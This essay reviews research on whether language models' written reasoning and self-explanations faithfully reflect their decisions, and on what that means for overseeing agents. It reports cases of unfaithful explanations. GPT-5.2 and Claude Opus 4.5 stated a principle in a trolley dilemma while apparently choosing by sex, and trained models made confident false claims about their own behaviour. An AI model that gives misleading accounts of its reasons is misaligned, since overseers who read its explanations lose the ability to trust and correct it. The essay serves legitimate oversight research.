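Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest letting an agent act only when, for example, ten copies of the model recommend the same plan. This would catch occasional errors but not shared biases. Ten copies of Qwen3-8B would almost certainly have agreed on *Phineas and Ferb*, and their agreement might have made the false explanation more convincing.

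### When the writing does some of the work

Researchers can also test faithfulness by altering the chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) explains the idea behind such tests: if negating a statement in the reasoning leaves the answer unchanged, the statement was irrelevant to the answer.

How much a model relies on its written reasoning depends on the task. Someone multiplying two long numbers on paper relies on what they write, but someone writing down why they prefer tea to coffee probably doesn't. According to *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), earlier research found that models' reasoning tends to be faithful when they need it to do the task well. In other cases, a model may keep writing long after it has reached an answer.

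A language model retains nothing between calls, so an agent on a long task needs a record of what it has already done. Isabella's agent, for example, couldn't have organised a party over two days without one. This is encouraging for anyone overseeing such an agent, because they can read the record. But the model may not need to write anything to choose between two plans within a single call, so the record is likely to be a better guide to what an agent will do than to why it chose to do it.

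*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) finds that the more uncertain a model was about its answer, the less faithful it tended to be at the step from reasoning to answer, with correlations from 0.33 to 0.80 across models and datasets. It finds no consistent link between faithfulness and giving the right answer. An agent with an excellent record could therefore still give the wrong reasons for what it does.

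### A test by prediction

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini claimed that if GPT-4 listed the pros and cons of a plan, the list would reliably match how it would change the plan in other circumstances. Experiments can check this claim, and Mayne and colleagues tested a similar idea on 18 models. By their definition, a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's answers to related questions, a property researchers call simulatability.

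In one task used by Mayne and colleagues, a model reads a description of a patient, decides whether the patient has heart disease and explains its decision. A second model, the predictor, sees the description and the decision, then predicts what the first model will decide about another patient who differs in one or two features, such as age. It makes this prediction once without the explanation and once with it. In other tasks, the first model decides whether an employee will leave a company or whether someone earns more than $50,000. The study used seven datasets, 7,000 pairs of questions and five predictors.

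They measured the benefit of an explanation by the normalised simulatability gain:

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

Here $A_{\text{with}}$ and $A_{\text{without}}$ are the predictors' accuracy with and without explanations. If they are right 80% of the time without explanations and 86% with them, the explanations have added 6 of a possible 20 percentage points, so the gain is 30%. A gain of 100% would mean the explanations made the predictions perfect, and a negative gain would mean the explanations made the predictions worse.

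All 18 models gave explanations that helped on average, with gains of 11% to 37%. These gains correspond to an increase of about 4 to 11 percentage points in the predictors' accuracy. Perfect prediction was impossible because a model may give different answers to the same question, but this randomness explains only part of the shortfall. Mayne and colleagues had Qwen3-32B answer each question many times and estimated that a predictor that always knew its most likely answer would have achieved a gain of 78%, compared with 36% from the model's explanations.

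Any sensible explanation might help a predictor, regardless of which model wrote it. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one that a model from another family had given for the same answer.

| Model family | Gain from the model's own explanation | Gain from another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
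| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The models' own explanations were better in every family, even when the outside model was stronger. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. But the advantage is small, because an outside model that was given only the question and the answer could provide roughly nine-tenths of the benefit by giving an explanation that made sense of the answer, much as John does when he explains why Betty stopped at a red light. Most of the benefit is therefore evidence that the models' decisions make sense to an outsider, and only a little of it shows that the models can report what happened inside them.

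### Four men and four women

Mayne and colleagues report separate figures for ten models. Depending on the model, between 6% and 15% of explanations were "highly misleading", meaning that all five predictors got the answer wrong after reading them. The smallest models had the highest rates.

In one case, GPT-5.2 faced a dilemma in which driving straight on would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. It chose to drive straight on, explaining that since the numbers were equal it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the sexes were swapped, the principle still required driving straight on, but GPT-5.2 swerved, again killing the men. Both choices fit a rule of sparing the women, but only the first fits the principle it stated. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly. Each model answered each question only once, so chance may have affected any single case.

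Moral dilemmas had the lowest average gain of the seven datasets, 6%, compared with 43% for predicting diabetes. The other results don't support reading the trolley case as a sign that models generally hide their prejudices. In the income task, explanations were more often highly misleading when a person's education or occupation changed, but not when their race, sex or age did. Mayne and colleagues think models mainly have trouble describing how they use the features most relevant to the task.

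### Messier questions

Karvonen and colleagues got worse results with less orderly material. They had an AI investigator look for unexpected behaviour in models' responses, mostly to real users' prompts, and edit the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Gemma-3-27B was asked to explain code containing a function called randomNum. When the function's two inputs were called "max" and "min", the model gave the wrong range for the function's results in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the inputs "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only 1 of 30.

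The researchers then asked five other models to predict whether particular edits would change the behaviour of the two models they tested, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B. The two models' explanations did not help the predictors. Training the two models to explain their behaviour helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the trained models often made confident, specific claims that were wrong.

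Tools for reading a network's internal activity didn't help either. Karvonen and colleagues tried sparse autoencoders and two newer tools that describe activity in words. The tools usually detected both the feature of the prompt that mattered and the behaviour it caused, but hardly ever the connection between them. Descriptions from one of the newer tools explicitly included the connection in only 0.6% of the cases where there was one. This weakens the hope that people could find a model's real reasons in its activity instead of relying on its stated ones, at least with current tools.

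Karvonen and colleagues suggest that their results may differ from Mayne and colleagues' because the tasks differed. A long conversation leaves room for many more possible reasons than a short patient profile and a yes-or-no question. The investigator also selected unexpected behaviour, for which an explanation that merely sounds sensible is more likely to be wrong. An overseer most needs a good explanation in these same cases.

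The two studies also differ on self-knowledge. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict how edits would affect their own behaviour. Other models trained on the same data predicted those effects just as well. This doesn't refute Mayne and colleagues, who tested explanations without special training, but the advantage of two to four points they found could easily disappear when the task changes.

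### Human readers

The predictors in both studies were language models, and people may use explanations differently. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 people to predict how GPT-4 would answer a follow-up to a yes-or-no question. Participants first saw only GPT-4's answer to the original question, and in a second phase they also saw its explanation. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, a gain of about 5% by Mayne and colleagues' formula. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

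With 700 questions in each phase, a two-point difference in accuracy could be due to chance. The rise in confidence is harder to attribute to chance, and it is worrying for anyone who wants people to oversee agents by reading their reasons. Explanations helped most when they stated a criterion that also applied to the follow-up question, but could mislead when they included a plausible detail that was irrelevant to it. One participant noticed that an explanation compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, and concluded that the model would judge police officers to be dangerous.

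The study was small, and GPT-4 is now an old model. Better explanations might help people more. But when Hong and Roth gave a language model the same questions, its predictions matched people's only about 60% of the time. The gains that Mayne and colleagues measured may therefore not apply to human readers.

### Acting on an explanation that may be wrong

An overseer can treat an agent's stated reason as a hypothesis and test it, even if the reason isn't faithful. Suppose a purchasing agent writes in its reasoning that it chose a supplier for the low price. The overseer can raise the price in the agent's file, run the agent again several times and see whether it still chooses that supplier. Karvonen and colleagues' automated investigations each included 5 to 15 such experiments and cost about one or two dollars. Being able to rerun the agent is an advantage over cases like Betty's, since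 nobody can rerun her drive with one of her beliefs changed.

What an explanation omits is much weaker evidence of how a model decided than what it includes. GPT-5.2 didn't mention sex in its reason for driving straight on, but sex may well have determined its choice. A bank that wants to know whether its loan agent discriminates against women should therefore change the sex given on the applications and compare the decisions, even if the agent's written reasons sound fair.

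Mayne and colleagues point out that their measure is an average and may not provide enough assurance where a single failure could be disastrous. The models they tested also had no clear incentive to mislead anyone, and nobody knows whether the results would hold for a model that did.

In their questions, the people described in each pair also differed in at most two features. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini imagine a much less familiar case, in which a language agent controlling a mining submarine meets an unknown intelligent species on the seabed. They admit that the agent might dangerously carry on mining, but they expect it would still give its reasoning in plain language. It probably would, but an explanation that helps predict a decision about a slightly older heart patient may not help predict whether the agent will stop mining.
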